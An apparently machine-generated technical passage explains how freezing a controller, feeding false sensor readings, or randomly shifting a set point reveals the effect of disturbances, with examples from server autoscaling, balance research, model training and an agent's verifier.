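Freezing the controller's output reveals the effect of load quickly. In Kennaway's simulation with a partly unmeasured disturbance, the measured part had a correlation of 0.042 with the controlled variable. With the output fixed, the correlation would be about 0.95, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about six independent rows instead of 4,400. But if traffic surges while the controller is frozen, users experience the full delay.

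Opening the loop at the sensor can do more damage, because the controller keeps acting. If the engineer feeds the server's controller a reading 10 milliseconds below the target, the controller removes two machines at every step. After ten steps it has removed 20 machines and raised real latency by 100 milliseconds. The engineer can avoid this by giving the false readings to a copy of the controller whose decisions nobody carries out, but would then learn only the controller's rule, not how its actions affect latency.

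Changing the set point is the mildest of the three interventions, and it is easier to do in engineered systems than in living ones. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, notes that engineers build control systems with a set point the user can adjust, whereas an organism sets its own internally, out of an experimenter's reach. If the server's operator raises the latency target by 20 milliseconds, the controller removes four machines and latency rises by the same amount as the target.

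Even smaller changes can be enough if they are random. Researchers who study human balance have a similar problem, because the body constantly corrects its own sway. According to *Assessment of balance control mechanisms in patient populations using perturbation-based modeling*, they can apply a continuous, irregular disturbance too weak for people to notice, so it hardly alters their normal balance.

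On the server, the operator could randomly set the target 5 milliseconds above or below its usual value at every step. These changes are unrelated to load because they are random. An engineer using old changes in a log can only assume that those changes were unrelated to load. Suppose load typically shifts latency by 100 milliseconds and has a correlation of 0.99 between steps. By comparing step-to-step changes in latency and in the correction, the operator could estimate the correction's effect to within about 10% (one standard error) after 800 steps, or a little over three hours if the controller acts every 15 seconds.

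Experiments on training carry a different risk, because they can permanently change the model. For example, if a researcher freezes the penalty that limits a model's drift, the model may drift much further than intended. The researcher should run such experiments on a copy of the model from a saved checkpoint. Changing the target KL divergence is milder but still affects what the model learns.

For an agent that retries failed steps, switching off the verifier has the same effect as freezing a controller. In the order-lookup example, about 25 runs with a working tool and 25 with a faulty one would then usually be enough to detect the tool's effect on failure, whereas detecting it from the ordinary log would take 2.7 million runs. Since more than half of the answers with the faulty tool would be wrong, the developers should use test orders instead of real customers' orders.

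An operator with several identical pools of servers can freeze the controller on one pool and leave the others running normally. This limits the damage and provides a comparison under the same traffic. But a dispatcher that balances the pools' queues would hide part of the effect by sending fewer requests to the frozen pool once it slows down, so the operator has to fix each pool's share of the traffic during the experiment.
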